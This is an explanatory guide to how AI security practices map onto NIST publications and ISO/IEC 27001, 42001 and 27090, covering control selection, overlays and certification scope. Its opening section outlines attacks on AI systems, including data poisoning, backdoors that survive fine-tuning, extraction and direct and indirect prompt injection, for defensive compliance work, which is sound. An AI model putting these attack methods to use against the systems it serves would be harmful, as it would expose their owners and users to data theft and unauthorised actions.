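# How AI security practices map onto NIST and ISO/IEC standards

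## The standards and what they are asked to protect

Security standards set out how an organisation should protect its computer systems and how an outsider can check whether it has done so. The standards most relevant to artificial intelligence come from two sources. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, issues "special publications" that US federal agencies follow and companies elsewhere also use. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly issue standards such as ISO/IEC 27001, which auditors use to certify how a company manages security. The publishers wrote most of these documents with ordinary software in mind.

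Customers, auditors and regulators now ask organisations that build or use AI to show that their security work meets NIST and ISO/IEC standards. Organisations usually respond with a crosswalk, a table that matches each practice to the clause it is supposed to satisfy. Anyone who writes or evaluates a crosswalk needs to know which parts of an AI system need protection, how people attack them, and what kind of document each standard is.

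### The parts of an AI system

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2e2025; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) divides an AI system into the data, the model, the processes for training, testing and deploying it, and the wider software around it. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST SP 800-218A; Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) is more detailed because it specifies what developers should protect. It includes, for example, reward models, which score another model's answers during training.

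Suppose a company adapts a language model to answer its customers' email. The training data are the texts the model learned from, including the company's own past correspondence. The pipeline is the chain of scripts and machines that cleans those texts, runs the training and stores the resulting model weights. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. The system prompt contains the standing instructions that the company places before each customer's message. Tools are functions the model can call, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund. The model's outputs matter for security because other software may act on them before anyone reads them.

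One company seldom holds all of this. Often one company trains the model, a second hosts it and a third uses it, so Booth and colleagues suggest that the companies agree in writing on who carries out each security task.

### The main attacks

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the attacker's aim, which may be to make a system unavailable, corrupt its results, or obtain private information. For generative AI, which produces text or images, they add a fourth aim, getting around the restrictions that an owner has placed on a model's use.

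- Poisoning is interference with a model while it trains. The attacker inserts or alters training examples (data poisoning) or changes the model or the training process itself (model poisoning). Some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains and replace what is there.
- Evasion is the alteration of an input so that a finished model gets it wrong, often with no change that a person would notice. Altered images have led vision systems to take stop signs for speed limit signs.
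- Extraction is the recovery, through queries, of something the owner meant to keep private: training data, the system prompt, or details of the model's architecture and weights.
- Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions in place of its operator's. In the direct form the attacker is the user. In the indirect form the attacker plants the text in a web page, email or document that the model later reads, and the user is often the victim.
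- Supply-chain compromise reaches a system through something its builders took from outside, such as a dataset, a software library or a ready-made model. Researchers have found that a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off, can survive a buyer's further training of such a model.

The most useful part of the taxonomy for choosing safeguards is probably its account of what each attack requires. Data poisoning requires control over some of the training data, indirect prompt injection requires control over something the model will read, and many extraction attacks require only permission to send queries. A safeguard has to remove that capability, limit it or expose its use. Encrypting the stored weights, for example, does not remove, limit or expose what an attacker can do through the public interface.

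Vassilev and colleagues also deliberately leave attacks on the underlying platforms to traditional cybersecurity, so their taxonomy doesn't cover an intruder who copies the weights with a stolen password. Booth and colleagues, however, list weight theft among the threats that developers should model. A crosswalk built from AI 100-2 alone could therefore miss a simple way to steal a model.

Most of the attacks carry identifiers, such as NISTAML.013 for data poisoning and NISTAML.015 for indirect prompt injection. In an annotated outline from January, NIST (2026) proposes using them to tie attacks to individual controls. The index of identifiers in the report by Vassilev and colleagues omits NISTAML.016 and NISTAML.017, which cover attacks on availability through indirect prompt injection and appear only in the body of the text. NIST has also flagged an error on the page where the index begins.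 In a bulletin of 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft new edition of the report centred on agents, meaning software that prompts a model repeatedly and lets it act through tools. Comments close on 18 December 2026, and the 2025 report is the one to cite until NIST finishes the new edition.

### Why the older standards fit awkwardly

Much of the older material fits AI systems well. A model runs on servers, sits in file storage and answers over a network, so a rule about who may open a file works for model weights as it does for payroll records. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes the controls in SP 800-53, the agency's general catalogue, as a common technical foundation for managing risk to AI systems, with methods "similar to those required for any type of software".

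Booth and colleagues write that AI poses a unique challenge because the boundary between system code and system data blurs, and because people operate these systems in plain human language. Programmers write the behaviour of ordinary software into code, which a colleague can read and compare with an earlier version. A trained model gets much of its behaviour from examples, so someone who alters enough of them changes that behaviour without editing any code. Booth and colleagues therefore extended a practice that had covered "all forms of code" to include data, and added separate tasks for protecting training data and weights.

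The same blurring occurs when the model is in use, because the operator's instructions and a stranger's document reach a language model as one stream of text. Vassilev and colleagues compare this with SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form becomes a database command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, but language models have no equally dependable separation. Since current defences do not stop every technique, Vassilev and colleagues suggest designing applications on the assumption that injection can succeed. "Validate the input" is therefore a precise instruction for a form that expects a date, but a much vaguer one for a chat window that has to accept any sentence a customer might write. A crosswalk that cites the same control for both can hide this difference.

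Evidence is also harder to get. Ordinary vulnerability scanning of model files can catch some supply-chain problems, but Vassilev and colleagues say that finding a poisoned model's hidden behaviour takes new methods. The final weights exist only after training, and Booth and colleagues acknowledge limits to how well developers can trace everything that went into them. They ask organisations to document the parts that secure development practices do not cover. Test results also go out of date, because a new attack can invalidate an earlier finding. In June, NIST (2026) announced a proof that extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI and supports a move to continuous monitoring and updating. A clause may require only a single check before release, which is weak support for a claim about a system that has been running for a year.

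### Kinds of document, and who checks them

A control is a safeguard that a standard names and an assessor can check. One example is least privilege, which means giving each person and program only the access the job requires. Conformity means meeting stated requirements. An attestation is a statement that someone has shown conformity, and an organisation may issue one about itself. Certification is attestation by an independent body, normally after an audit. A supplier's statement on its website that it conforms to a standard is therefore quite different evidence from an auditor's certificate, though sales material tends not to distinguish between them.

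NIST's SP 800-53 is a control catalogue, meaning a numbered list of controls. Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001 is a shorter one. Under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act, US federal agencies must select controls from SP 800-53. Assessors examine whether the controls work, and a senior official then decides whether the system may operate. The official can refuse if the results are bad enough. A private company that chooses to use SP 800-53 does not have to account to anyone for how it does so, unless it has promised a customer or regulator that it will.

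Development frameworks describe how to build software securely. NIST publishes the Secure Software Development Framework, and SP 800-218A is the version annotated for AI models. Booth and colleagues write that SP 800-218A is "not a checklist to follow", and they leave the deployment and operation of AI systems out of scope. NIST does not certify anyone against it. A buyer can instead make the tasks contractual obligations by specifying in an agreement which party performs each one and how each party will attest to having done so.

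ISO/IEC 27001 belongs to a third kind, the certifiable management system. It sets requirements for an information security management system (ISMS), the cycle of risk assessment, treatment, audit and review by which an organisation runs its security. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for a comparable cycle for managing AI. ISO and IEC write these standards, but separate certification bodies audit organisations and issue the certificates, and national accreditation bodies check the competence of those certification bodies. If an organisation falls short and does not correct the fault, the certification body can refuse, suspend or withdraw the certificate. The auditors examine the management cycle within a stated scope and may never test any of the organisation's models for prompt injection.

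Guidance explains and advises but sets no requirements that an organisation could fail to meet. AI 100-2 is guidance, and it states that it creates no legal standard and no "defense under any law". NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) is also guidance, a preliminary draft that arranges advice on AI under the outcomes of the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework. According to *ISO/IEC 27090* (IsecT, 2026), the new standard of that number gives about a page of advice on each of at least a dozen threats to AI systems. Guidance is useful for finding threats that an organisation has overlooked, but citing it does very little to show that the organisation has dealt with them.

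Inventory formats are narrower. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. The two main SBOM formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP. A program can check that a file follows the format, but not whether the supplier left a component out. Any penalty for an omission comes from the buyer or regulator who asked for the list.

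Unlike all of these, law applies whether or not an organisation opts in. Legislatures pass it, public authorities or courts enforce it, and breaking it can bring fines or an order to take a product off the market. The European Union links law to standards through harmonised standards. The European Commission requests a standard from the European standards bodies and cites it in the Official Journal. A company that follows the cited standard gains a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements the standard covers. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate does not create that presumption by itself.

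The table gives the main documents as they stood in early December 2026.

| Document | Issuer | Kind | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53, Revision 5 | NIST | Control catalogue | September 2020; release 5.2.0 in August 2025 | Final; mandatory for US federal agencies, voluntary for others |
| SP 800-53 overlays for AI (COSIS, formerly COSAiS) | NIST | Adjustments to the catalogue for AI systems | Annotated outline, January 2026 | In development; NIST planned to finish the series in 2027 |
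| SP 800-218A | NIST | Development framework, annotated for AI | July 2024 | Final; voluntary outside government |
| AI 100-2e2025 | NIST | Guidance: attack taxonomy | March 2025 | Final; draft successor, SP 2400-102e2026, open for comment |
| Cybersecurity AI Profile (IR 8596) | NIST | Guidance | December 2025 | Preliminary draft |
| SP 800-61, Revision 3 | NIST | Guidance: incident response | April 2025 | Final; update planned |
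| ISO/IEC 27001:2022 | ISO and IEC | Certifiable management system, with a control catalogue in Annex A | October 2022 | Published |
| ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | ISO and IEC | Certifiable management system for AI | December 2023 | Published |
| ISO/IEC 27090:2026 | ISO and IEC | Guidance: threats to AI systems | October 2026 | Published, first edition |
| SPDX 3.0 | Linux Foundation | Inventory format | April 2024 | Published |
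| CycloneDX (ECMA-424) | OWASP and Ecma International | Inventory format | First Ecma edition, June 2024 | Published |
| AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 | European Union | Law | June 2024 | In force since August 2024; duties apply in stages |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 | European Union | Law | October 2024 | In force since December 2024; duties apply in stages |

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the update to SP 800-61 as future work. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence". According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, an executive order of 29 September 2026 required US departments and agencies to use that term in place of "Artificial Intelligence", and NIST renamed its overlay project but left earlier publications unchanged. The term does not indicate how capable a system is, and anyone searching NIST's catalogue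 has to search for both terms.

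## Choosing controls from the NIST publications

NIST's advice on AI security is spread across several documents, and the overlays for SP 800-53 and the AI profile of the Cybersecurity Framework are still unfinished. An organisation can choose most of its controls now, because the selection procedure is the same as for any other system.

### From impact level to control set

The organisation first categorises the system under FIPS 199, a US federal standard. It separately rates the harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause as low (limited), moderate (serious) or high (severe or catastrophic). The highest of the three ratings becomes the impact level of the whole system.

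For the company whose model answers customers' email, confidentiality and integrity are both moderate, because leaked correspondence or a forged message that triggered refunds would do serious harm. Availability is low, because staff could answer the email by hand for a day or two. The system as a whole is therefore moderate.

Model weights are easy to forget at this stage because they don't look like records about anyone. Booth and colleagues recommend that developers track which models were trained on sensitive data and consider limiting access to those models to people already allowed to see that data. This suggests that the weights should get at least the confidentiality rating of the most sensitive data used to train them.

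The next step is to select a baseline of controls. SP 800-53 contains roughly a thousand controls and control enhancements, grouped into families with two-letter codes such as AC for access control. An enhancement strengthens a base control and has its number in brackets. For example, SC-07 is boundary protection, and SC-07(10) adds measures against exfiltration, the unauthorised transfer of data out of a system. A companion document, SP 800-53B, lists a baseline for each impact level. The moderate baseline has fewer than 300 entries.

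The organisation then tailors the baseline. It drops controls that don't apply to its system, adds controls for risks the baseline doesn't cover, and fills in the parameters, which are blanks such as how often to scan for vulnerabilities. An overlay is published tailoring for one kind of system. NIST's description of the AI project lists the possible steps: selecting controls from the catalogue, modifying them for unusual risks, adding guidance for implementers, and setting parameter values.

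A crosswalk is likely to be more complete if it starts from the baseline, which covers backups, account management and much else that no AI attack brings to mind. Someone who starts from a list of AI attacks and finds a control for each will probably leave these out.

### How NIST builds an AI overlay

NIST's annotated outline of January 2026 describes its method and tries it on predictive AI, meaning models that forecast or classify. One of the two example systems predicts machine failures from sensor readings, and the other screens job applicants' CVs. The method has three steps, illustrated here with a single attack, model extraction through queries (NISTAML.031).

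1. Map the attacks and mitigations in AI 100-2 to SP 800-53 controls. The outline links model extraction to three enhancements: SC-05(03), which monitors for denial-of-service attacks, SC-07(10), which prevents exfiltration, and SI-04(02), which uses automated tools to monitor a system in real time.
2. Identify the controls that the organisation should already have because they belong to the moderate baseline. SI-04(02) does, and the other two do not.
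3. Tailor the controls to the use case. For SC-07(10), NIST adds guidance on information that leaks through ordinary use of a deployed model. It suggests testing whether an attacker can plant data that later helps to extract more. For SI-04(02), it extends monitoring to every interaction with the datasets and algorithms behind the model.

The overlay can include controls that are already in the baseline. Five of the 11 entries that NIST worked through are baseline controls, and the overlay explains what each should cover in an AI system. An overlay may also list an enhancement without its base control, on the assumption that the underlying IT system already has it. A company that implemented only the listed entries would therefore lack most of the moderate baseline.

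NIST assumes that the organisation has a working risk management process and a moderate-impact system with the moderate baseline already in place. It asked reviewers for alternatives and plans to revisit the assumption. Until it does, a start-up without a baseline has to build one first, and the owner of a high-impact system has to repeat the second step against the high baseline.

Each entry has the same fields. The table fills them in for RA-05, the control for vulnerability scanning.

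| Field | Proposed entry for RA-05 |
|---|---|
| Control ID and name | RA-05, Vulnerability Monitoring and Scanning |
| Selected in the moderate baseline | Yes |
| Life-cycle phase | Continuous (the other options are model training, deployment and maintenance) |
| Assumptions | The organisation can build on its existing scanning processes and tools |
| Tailoring: control language | No change |
| Tailoring: parameters | Scan at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals that the organisation sets from its risk assessment |
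| Tailoring: discussion | Consider how to extend scanning to machine learning frameworks, frequently updated libraries, changing computing resources and model artifacts |
| Attack IDs | NISTAML.024 (targeted poisoning) and NISTAML.026 (model poisoning) |

An entry can also suggest related controls and further references. NIST doesn't change the control language in any of the 11, and it proposes parameter values only for RA-05. The rest of the AI-specific material is in the discussion, often in sentences that begin "organizations consider". An assessor would therefore apply the same requirement to an AI system as to a payroll server, with the discussion as advice. A supplier could plausibly satisfy the wording of RA-05 with an ordinary scanner that never opens a model file, so anyone judging a crosswalk should ask what the scanner covers.

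NIST proposes 48 more controls and enhancements for the predictive overlay but has not yet written guidance for them. They include input validation (SI-10), output filtering (SI-15), provenance (SR-04) and differential privacy (SI-19(06)), which adds calculated noise so that results reveal little about any one person. NIST calls the list incomplete and has asked whether AI needs controls that are not in SP 800-53.

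The links to attacks also need checking before anyone copies them. The entry for SC-05(03) gives advice on two availability problems, runaway queries and a model that exhausts its own resources, but its only attack identifier is for model extraction. The draft new edition of NIST's taxonomy adds a second index, for attacks on agents, so a crosswalk should record which edition its identifiers come from.

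### What NIST has released, and under which name

The outline sets out five volumes.

| Volume | Subject | Planned public draft |
|---|---|---|
| IR 8605 | Overview and methodology | By the end of June 2026 |
| IR 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | By the end of June 2026 |
| IR 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI | During 2026 and 2027 |
| IR 8605C | Security controls for AI developers | During 2026 and 2027 |
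| IR 8605D | Using agentic AI, with one agent or several | During 2026 and 2027 |

NIST planned to finish the series in 2027, if resources allowed. This was already later than its original schedule, which called for a public draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. On 2 December 2026, the NIST project page had only the August 2025 concept paper and the January outline, and the first two volumes were about five months late. A supplier who says its product follows "the NIST AI overlay" is referring, at best, to a discussion draft with 11 sample entries.

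The delay matters most for generative AI and agents. None of the 11 entries cites an identifier for prompt injection. The closest is SI-03(08), detection of unauthorised commands, where NIST advises checking incoming data for system commands much as programmers check for SQL injection. This check suits a model that reads sensor values but helps much less against prompt injection.

A chatbot builder can still apply the three steps to the attacks on generative AI in AI 100-2. The resulting control set would be the builder's own work and should be labeled that way in the crosswalk. Developers are waiting for IR 8605C, in which NIST wants to map SP 800-53 to the practices in SP 800-218A and to its draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models. The project description lists the resources for that mapping as "pending".

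NIST now writes "Super Intelligence" for AI because of a White House order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It made the change to the overlay project on 20 October, and the web page for its other AI project is now headed *Cyber SI Profile*. According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now, but Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026) reports that it gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new one. Contracts and policies that refer to "AI systems" probably need no immediate change. Crosswalks should cite documents by number and date, since titles may change between draft and final versions. Numbers can change too, as with the draft successor to AI 100-2.

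### SP 800-218A and the framework beneath it

SP 800-218A is a community profile of version 1.1 of the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), which NIST publishes as SP 800-218. This means that NIST took the framework's practices and added priorities and advice for one use, in this case developing AI models. Booth and colleagues say that the profile should be used only together with SP 800-218.

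The profile has 20 practices, divided into 48 tasks, in four groups:

- Prepare the Organization (PO) covers security requirements, roles, training, tools and the protection of development environments.
- Protect Software (PS) covers access to code, data and weights, and the records that let a customer check a release.
- Produce Well-Secured Software (PW) is the largest group and runs from threat modelling through data checks and coding to testing and default settings.
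- Respond to Vulnerabilities (RV) covers finding flaws, fixing them and tracing their causes.

Every task has a suggested priority for AI model development: 21 are high, 22 medium and five low. Booth and colleagues offer the priorities as a starting point and expect organisations to set their own. A low priority means a task is useful but generally no more important than most others. Archiving the files for each release is one of the five low-priority tasks, and a company that expects to investigate incidents may well want to raise its priority.

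Most tasks also have numbered items specific to AI. An R item is a recommendation, something the organisation should do. A C item is something it should consider doing, and an N item is a note. The letters affect what a company can claim. Under PS.1.1, on storing code securely, R4 recommends giving people and programs only indirect access to model weights, and C1 suggests considering whether to prevent all human access. If a crosswalk cites only "PS.1.1" instead of a specific item such as "PS.1.1.R4", the reader can't tell whether the company followed R4, C1 or neither.

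Ten tasks have no AI-specific items, so the developer has to rely on the general advice in SP 800-218 for them. One of these tasks, PW.2.1, is high priority and calls for a design review by someone who did not work on the design.

Version 1.1 of the SSDF lacks six of the profile's tasks:

- PO.5.3: monitor software continuously in development environments for suspicious behaviour (high priority).
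- PS.1.2: protect training, testing, fine-tuning and aligning data from unauthorised access and change (high).
- PS.1.3: do the same for model weights and configuration parameters (high).
- PW.3.1: analyse data for poisoning, bias, homogeneity and tampering before using it (high).
- PW.3.2: track the provenance of data where it is known, and document where it is not (medium).
- PW.3.3: include adversarial samples, inputs made to fool the model, in training and testing data (medium).

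Five of the six are about data or weights, the parts of an AI system that a framework for ordinary software was most likely to miss. If a supplier says that it maps its AI development to the SSDF but its table includes none of the six, it has probably just relabeled a mapping of its ordinary software process.

The profile covers finding data, model design, training, fine-tuning and evaluation, and building a model into other software. It excludes deployment, operation and most of data governance. It addresses only cybersecurity, so an organisation has to manage privacy, intellectual property and bias by other means.

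Despite the exclusion, some tasks in the RV group overlap with operation. RV.1.1 recommends logging and analysing all of a model's inputs and outputs, and RV.2.2 recommends criteria for withdrawing a model or returning to an earlier version. Both are likely to involve whoever runs the live system. But these few tasks aren't enough to show that a company operates a system securely, so it still needs SP 800-53.

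The profile does not map its practices to SP 800-53. Its AI-specific references are to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, OWASP's list of the top ten risks for language model applications, and the 2023 edition of AI 100-2. A developer whose customer wants SP 800-53 control numbers has to start with the general references in SP 800-218 and identify the remaining controls independently. IR 8605C should eventually reduce that work.

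NIST is revising the base framework. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) contains new and improved practices, tasks and examples. NIST released it as a first public draft on 17 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. In March 2026 NIST still listed version 1.1, from February 2022, as the final edition. SP 800-218A builds on version 1.1, so its task numbers could differ from those in a final version 1.2. Anyone making a crosswalk should check the current edition and write the version beside each identifier.

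### The Cyber AI Profile

The Cybersecurity Framework works at a higher level than SP 800-53 or the SSDF. It describes outcomes for a whole organisation's security programme, grouped under six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. The functions divide into categories and then into 106 subcategories. In *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) go through the subcategories and add considerations about AI where they have something specific to say.

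The Cyber AI Profile has three focus areas. Secure covers protecting the AI systems that an organisation uses or builds. Defend covers using AI to improve the organisation's own security work, for example by sorting alerts. Thwart covers withstanding attackers who use AI, for example to write convincing phishing messages. For each focus area, every subcategory has a proposed priority of 1 (high), 2 (moderate) or 3 (foundational). Foundational does not mean unimportant, and Megas and colleagues call the ratings subjective.

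Subcategory GV.OC-05 shows how a row works. Its outcome is that the organisation understands and communicates which services it depends on. Under Secure, it has priority 1, and the advice is to identify the business results that rely on AI and tell the relevant teams. Under Defend, it has priority 2, and the advice is to do the same for security tools that use AI. Under Thwart, it has priority 3, and the entry reads "Standard cybersecurity practices apply", the phrase used where AI raises no special consideration.

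Only the Secure column directly concerns whether an AI system is safe from attack. GV.OC-03, on understanding legal and contractual requirements, has priority 3 in that column but priority 1 under Defend, where the draft suggests that AI tools can help with compliance work. Someone who chose controls by the highest priority in each row would therefore mix protecting AI systems with buying AI security products.

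The rows also list SP 800-53 controls. For GV.OC-05, these include PM-11, on defining mission and business processes, and SA-09, on external system services. Megas and colleagues took the control references unchanged from NIST's general mapping between the Cybersecurity Framework and SP 800-53, rather than choosing them for the AI advice in the same row. The references are therefore a reasonable place to start looking for controls, but weak evidence that a particular control addresses a particular AI risk.

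NIST took comments on the preliminary draft from 16 December 2025 to 30 January 2026, and warned in the draft that it could change significantly. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants at a January workshop raised the profile's stability over time, the need for consistent AI terms and a wish for guidance tied to specific risks. NIST held three more working sessions in April and May 2026. In mid-November its project page still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments", and the next stage will be an initial public draft.

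### Which document to start from

A model developer should start with SP 800-218A and SP 800-218 together. The 21 high-priority tasks are a workable first pass, and the developer should address the six tasks added for AI even if it postpones other work. The servers, storage and accounts used for training then need an SP 800-53 baseline, like any other system.

SP 800-53 is a better starting point than SP 800-218A for a company that builds a product around someone else's model, because most of the company's exposure comes from running the system, which SP 800-218A doesn't cover. The company should categorise the whole product, including the tools the model can call, take the matching baseline, and work through the attacks in AI 100-2 using NIST's three steps. The January outline will help if the product predicts or classifies. The company mainly needs the integration tasks from SP 800-218A,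 especially PW.4.4, which covers checking the integrity, provenance and security of an acquired model before using it.

A buyer has more control over the contract than over how the model was developed. It can use SP 800-218A to word its questions to the supplier precisely, down to individual recommendations. The buyer should also categorise its own system rather than rely on the supplier's rating, because the harm depends on the buyer's data and on what the buyer lets the product do. A chatbot that is low impact on a museum's website could be high impact in a hospital. If the buyer already organises its security programme around the Cybersecurity Framework, the Secure column of the Cyber AI Profile can help it find gaps. Making conformity with the profile a condition of purchase would be unwise while NIST is still rewriting it.

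## Bringing AI into an ISO/IEC 27001 management system

NIST does not certify organisations against its publications, so an organisation that needs a certificate for its customers often turns to ISO/IEC 27001. Clauses 4 to 10 set out mandatory requirements for running an information security management system (ISMS). None of them is specific to AI, so models, training data and pipelines go through the same process as other information assets, such as payroll. The certificate's value to a buyer depends largely on the decisions the organisation makes during that process.

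### The cycle, applied to a model

The organisation first defines the scope of its ISMS, which is the set of activities, sites and systems it covers. Clause 4.3 requires the organisation to consider where its work depends on work done by other organisations. A company that uses a language model to answer customers' email might limit the scope to its customer service department. If its engineers retrain the model on rented machines, that scope could leave those machines out.

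An inventory of assets usually comes next, although it is an Annex A control rather than a clause. The company would do better to list the past correspondence, each saved copy of the model weights, the system prompt and the credentials that let the model issue refunds separately than to enter "email assistant" as a single asset, because they are stored in different places and may have different owners. Copies of the weights that engineers save partway through training are easy to miss.

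The organisation sets its own criteria for the risk assessment. For each risk to confidentiality, integrity or availability, it names an owner and estimates the likelihood and consequences. One risk might be that hidden instructions in a customer's email cause the model to issue a refund nobody approved. NIST's attack taxonomy is a good source of such risks, but ISO/IEC 27001 doesn't require organisations to consult it.

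The company then decides how to treat each risk. It could take the refund tool away from the model, require staff to approve each refund, or accept the risk if the sums are small. *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison*, a clause-by-clause table from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), includes a note that organisations can "design controls as required, or identify them from any source". The company can therefore include a NIST task such as PS.1.3, on protecting weights, in its treatment plan and still be certified to ISO/IEC 27001.

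The Statement of Applicability records the result. It lists the necessary controls, with the reason for including each one and whether the organisation has implemented it, and gives the reason for leaving out any Annex A control. A control can be listed before the organisation has implemented it, so a reader should check its implementation status.

Once the management system is running, the organisation has to measure how well it works. According to ANSI, the 2022 edition moved the statement that measurement methods should give comparable and reproducible results from a note into the main text of clause 9.1. This is harder for a language model than for a firewall, because the same attack may fail once and succeed the next time. To compare resistance to prompt injection from one quarter to the next, a company needs a fixed set of attacks and a fixed number of attempts. The organisation also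 has to control outside products and services that are relevant to the ISMS, which would include a model it rents from a supplier.

Internal auditors then check the ISMS against the standard and the organisation's own rules. They have to be objective and impartial, so the engineer who built the training pipeline shouldn't audit it. Senior managers review the audit results, the risk assessment and progress on the risk treatment plan.

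The certification body audits the organisation only after this, normally in two stages. Its auditors first read the documents and judge whether the organisation is ready. They then interview staff and sample records to see whether people do what the documents describe. According to Salesforce's *ISO 27001* page, a certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year and a renewal audit at the end.

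A model developer may release several models between annual audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an accurate finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. It recommends that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds and withdraw the finding automatically when those conditions change. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate has an expiry date, but releasing a new model doesn't cancel it. The standard does require a new risk assessment when significant changes occur, and the organisation would be wise to specify in advance that a new base model, tool or source of training data counts as a significant change.

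### What Annex A settles

Annex A is a list of 93 controls in four themes.

| Theme | Numbers | Example | New in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisational | 5.1 to 5.37 | Inventory of information and other assets (5.9) | 3 |
| People | 6.1 to 6.8 | Security awareness and training (6.3) | 0 |
| Physical | 7.1 to 7.14 | Storage media (7.10) | 1 |
| Technological | 8.1 to 8.34 | Privileged access rights (8.2) | 7 |

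The 2013 edition had 114 controls, and the editors merged 56 of them into 24. A crosswalk that cites Annex A numbers such as A.9.2.3 uses the old edition and needs redoing. The transition period ended on 31 October 2025, so a certificate against the 2013 edition is no longer current.

The 2022 text of ISO/IEC 27001 describes Annex A as a list of "possible" controls and says that it is not exhaustive. People often read the annex as a list of things a certified company must do, which the 2013 text encouraged by calling the list comprehensive. IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27001 Custom controls* (2025) considers whether the listed controls are necessary or the list is a check against forgetting something common. IsecT argues for the second reading, because an earlier part of the same clause leaves it to the organisation to determine which controls are necessary. On that reading, the Annex A controls are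 discretionary for certification.

Suppose two developers each train a large model and hold a valid certificate. The first rates theft of its weights as a severe risk, so it keeps them on a few machines, limits how much data can leave those machines and requires two people to approve any copy. The second plans to publish its weights within months, so it rates theft as minor and lets every researcher download them. Both truthfully list access control as "included, implemented" in their Statements of Applicability. An auditor could challenge the second developer if its rating contradicted its own criteria, but not only because another developer protects its weights better.

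The Statement of Applicability has a further weakness for AI. An organisation must justify leaving out an Annex A control, but Annex A has no control specifically for model weights, data poisoning or prompt injection. If the risk assessment overlooks one of these, a reader cannot tell from the statement that it is missing.

In *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act*, Pötsch (2024) compared the 2023 edition of IT-Grundschutz, the German government's ISO 27001-compatible security catalogue, with an AI security framework from the EU's cybersecurity agency. He found that the existing modules on backups, cloud services, outsourcing and general software were usable for AI systems, but proposed four new ones for AI governance, data, models and the platforms that run them. This is one author's judgement about a German catalogue, but Grundschutz is much more detailed than ISO 27001's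 Annex A, so Annex A probably has a gap at least as large.

### The AI standards around ISO/IEC 27001

ISO/IEC 42001, the certifiable standard for AI management systems, has the same clause structure as ISO/IEC 27001, so a company can run one programme of audits and management reviews for both. ISO/IEC 42001 covers more than security. For example, the organisation has to assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society, and Annex A of the standard includes matters such as data quality and information for users. A company could therefore meet much of the standard without storing its model weights securely.

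Pötsch recommends starting with the information security management system (ISMS) and sorting its controls into those that already address AI security, those that need an AI supplement, and those the company must write from scratch. The AI management system then adds concerns other than security. He points out that the ISO standards don't clearly define the boundary between the two systems. In a company with separate security and AI governance teams, each could assume that the other handles data poisoning. A crosswalk that cites both standards should name the team and the system responsible for each risk.

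ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, including what their auditors need to know. Some developers already had ISO/IEC 42001 certificates by then, so a buyer relying on an early certificate could ask whether the body that issued it now follows ISO/IEC 42006.

ISO/IEC 27090, the guidance on threats to AI systems, is not certifiable. The catalogue entry of the Serbian standards institute, ISS's *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026), dates its publication to 14 October 2026. *ISO/IEC 27090*, IsecT's page on the standard, lists the main parts:

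- Clause 5 covers the application of information security to AI systems.
- Clause 6 describes the types of compromise, including poisoning, evasion, model theft and prompt injection. It also includes membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data.
- Clause 7 covers mitigations and how they interact with the threats and with one another.
- Annex A maps attacks to assets and to stages of the life cycle.
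- Annex B gives AI-specific versions of conventional attacks.
- Annex C is about federated machine learning, in which several parties train a shared model without pooling their data.

Within an ISMS, the new standard's Annex A is likely to help most with the inventory and the risk assessment, and clause 7 with risk treatment. A company that adopts a mitigation from clause 7 can add it to its Statement of Applicability as a custom control. The certification auditor can then check that control, even though the standard's advice was optional.

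ISO/IEC 27090 does not cover every AI risk, however. According to IsecT's commentary, it concentrates on deliberate attacks and largely disregards accidents, such as design flaws, bugs and power failures, as well as insiders at the organisations that build or use AI. It also leaves out harm that AI systems do to third parties, attacks by one AI system on another, and the use of AI in defence. The gaps on accidents and insiders matter most for an ISMS, because ISO/IEC 27001 covers any loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, whatever the cause. For example, an employee who already has permission to read a model's weights may be more likely to steal them than an outsider who tries to reconstruct them through queries. The related ISO/IEC 27091, also a guidance document, covers privacy in AI systems.

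### What a certificate covers

A company can choose a narrow scope for its certificate. For example, a developer that trains models on its own cluster and serves them to customers from a commercial cloud might certify only "the ISMS supporting the hosted API". The auditors would examine the cloud accounts, the staff who run the service and the way new models arrive there. They may have no reason to visit the training cluster, which belongs to a research department outside the scope. But the same weights are stored in both places, so a thief could take them from the cluster instead. The certificate would be valid and its scope honestly worded, even though the copy on the cluster may be less well protected and no auditor has examined it.

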